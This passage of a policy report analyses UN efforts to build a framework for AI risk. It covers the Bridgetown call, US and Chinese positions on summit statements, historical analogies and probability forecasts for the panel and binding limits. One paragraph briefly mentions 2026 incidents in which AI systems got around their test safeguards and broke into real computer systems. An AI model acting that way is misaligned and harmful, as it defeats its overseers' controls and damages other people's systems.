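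The third call came on 23 November from a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that Guterres hosted with the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley. They asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would cover shared approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He expects countries to use it to build their own safety institutions, which many lack. Low-income countries have six teams that respond to computer security incidents, compared with 500 in high-income countries.

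The Bridgetown text is an appeal by the two hosts, so no government has yet promised to act on it. Berliner Zeitung reports that the text names no donors for a proposed $3 billion fund to help poorer countries. Guterres will have left office before governments can do much about the appeal, but he plans to advise his successor to give special attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Governments cut his Emergency Platform down to almost nothing, which is a discouraging precedent.

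### What the United States and China have accepted

The table includes two earlier summit statements, one from Paris in 2025 and one from New Delhi in 2026.

| Text or decision | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 countries | Refused to sign | Signed |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | No vote | Let it pass | Let it pass |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | 117 to 2 | Against | In favour |
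| New Delhi summit statement, February 2026 | 86 countries | Signed | Signed |
| Norwegian-Finnish call, September 2026 | 20 countries at launch, later 32 | Not a first signatory | Not a first signatory |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 6 countries at first, later 18 | Treasury secretary attended; not a first signatory | Not a first signatory |
| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | Issued by the hosts | No known commitment | No known commitment |

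Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that Vice-President JD Vance warned at the 2025 summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". According to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*, the United States did sign a year later in New Delhi, but that text contained only voluntary initiatives, and a White House adviser at the summit rejected any global governance of AI. The American government seems willing to sign general statements as long as they give the UN no authority.

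China is friendlier to the UN's role, but its support has required little of it so far. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China's delegate wanted it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. The panel cannot inspect Chinese laboratories, and China was not an early signatory of either call for independent evaluation. The two powers may prefer to deal with each other directly. Berliner Zeitung reports that they are setting up a hotline on AI, which they can do without the UN.

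### Whether old cases apply to AI

One objection to all these comparisons is that AI develops too fast. The UN took 21 months to get from the Compact to a preliminary report, and the panel expects that AI agents will soon complete work that takes human programmers days or weeks. An AI report may be out of date before the Assembly has debated it, while a climate report is still useful several years after publication.

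The panel can partly keep up with the speed of AI by publishing briefs between its annual reports. It published one on loss of control in September and another, on building AI capacity, the day before the Bridgetown summit. Negotiators have no similar way to speed up an agreement. The speed of AI makes the limits seen in the old cases more serious, because an agreement that takes as long as the Kyoto Protocol did would arrive far too late. It is therefore a poor reason to dismiss those cases.

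AI is also unusually concentrated. The panel cites a recent estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Targets on tuberculosis depended on health services in nearly every country, but limits on advanced AI would depend mainly on two governments and a few companies. Concentration has helped before. A few chemical companies made most of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed on binding limits a little over two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But the United States led that effort, and the largest manufacturer came to support it once substitutes looked feasible.

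Nuclear weapons are the less hopeful comparison. Only a few states have them, so few would need to sign a deal to give them up, but those states have not agreed to one.

Supporters of the new calls reply that the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems got around the safeguards of their tests and broke into real computer systems, changed the politics. Gill gave Goldberg this as the reason for the Bridgetown summit and said that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the Assembly that September, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. The Norwegian-Finnish call cites the incidents too. Some industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked for slower development that September, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta did not.

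Demand has risen, but a speech doesn't commit a government to act, and some of the 135 were probably interested mainly in AI's benefits. Covid-19 created far more political demand than these incidents have, and governments still have not finished the pandemic treaty they began in 2021. So far the incidents have led to calls, meetings and some promises by companies, but they have not led any major government to accept outside inspection of its developers.

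### Forecasts

We can estimate the chance of survival from how often UN bodies get through a scheduled review. The Human Rights Council has survived two reviews, the Peacebuilding Commission four, the High-Level Political Forum one and the Internet Governance Forum three, for a total of ten out of ten. Laplace's rule gives an 11/12, or 92 per cent, chance of surviving the next one. At 92 per cent per review, the chance of surviving three more is 78 per cent. If the two commissions that governments abolished in 2006 and 2013 count as failures, the estimate for the next review falls to 11/14, or 79 per cent.

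The probabilities below are this report's own judgements. They take into account American opposition, the UN's lack of cash, and the Assembly's ability to continue either body by majority vote.

| Outcome | By end of 2028 | By end of 2035 | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel still exists and publishes reports | 90% | 75% | Loss of funding, or a scandal about its independence |
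| The dialogue still meets | 88% | 70% | A merger with the internet forum |
| UN members adopt a non-binding framework on AI risk | 25% | 60% | Support from the next Secretary-General |
| Ten countries cite the panel's findings in laws or binding rules | 15% | 50% | A strong first full report in 2027 |
| A sound study shows that the panel changed policy in several countries | 2% | 15% | Laws that clearly follow one of its findings |
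| An international body can inspect leading developers in both the United States and China | 1% | 10% | A deal between the two governments |
| Binding international limits apply to leading developers in both countries | 2% | 12% | A much more harmful incident |
| Governments negotiate such limits through the UN | Under 1% | 4% | American support for a UN role |

The panel will probably influence national policy most in countries that have no institute of their own to test AI. Their officials could use its reports to decide which risks to prepare for. This influence will be hard to prove, because Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that more than 30 governments have backed since 2023. A ministry that adopts one of his warnings could have taken it from the panel or from that report.

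The framework that Guterres wants by November 2027 will probably miss its deadline. Governments have only just heard the proposal, and they already have to prepare for the second dialogue and the Compact's review. Its chances of being adopted are better in the longer term, because a framework that each country adapts for itself would require little of anyone, and UN members often agree on such texts.

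Limits on leading developers are much less likely because they would require the United States and China to restrain companies that each sees as strategic assets. Any limits are more likely to start with national law, a deal between the two countries or conditions on access to a large market than with the UN. The panel could still supply the evidence for them, as the IPCC did for the climate convention, but governments acting outside the UN process would have to decide to use it.
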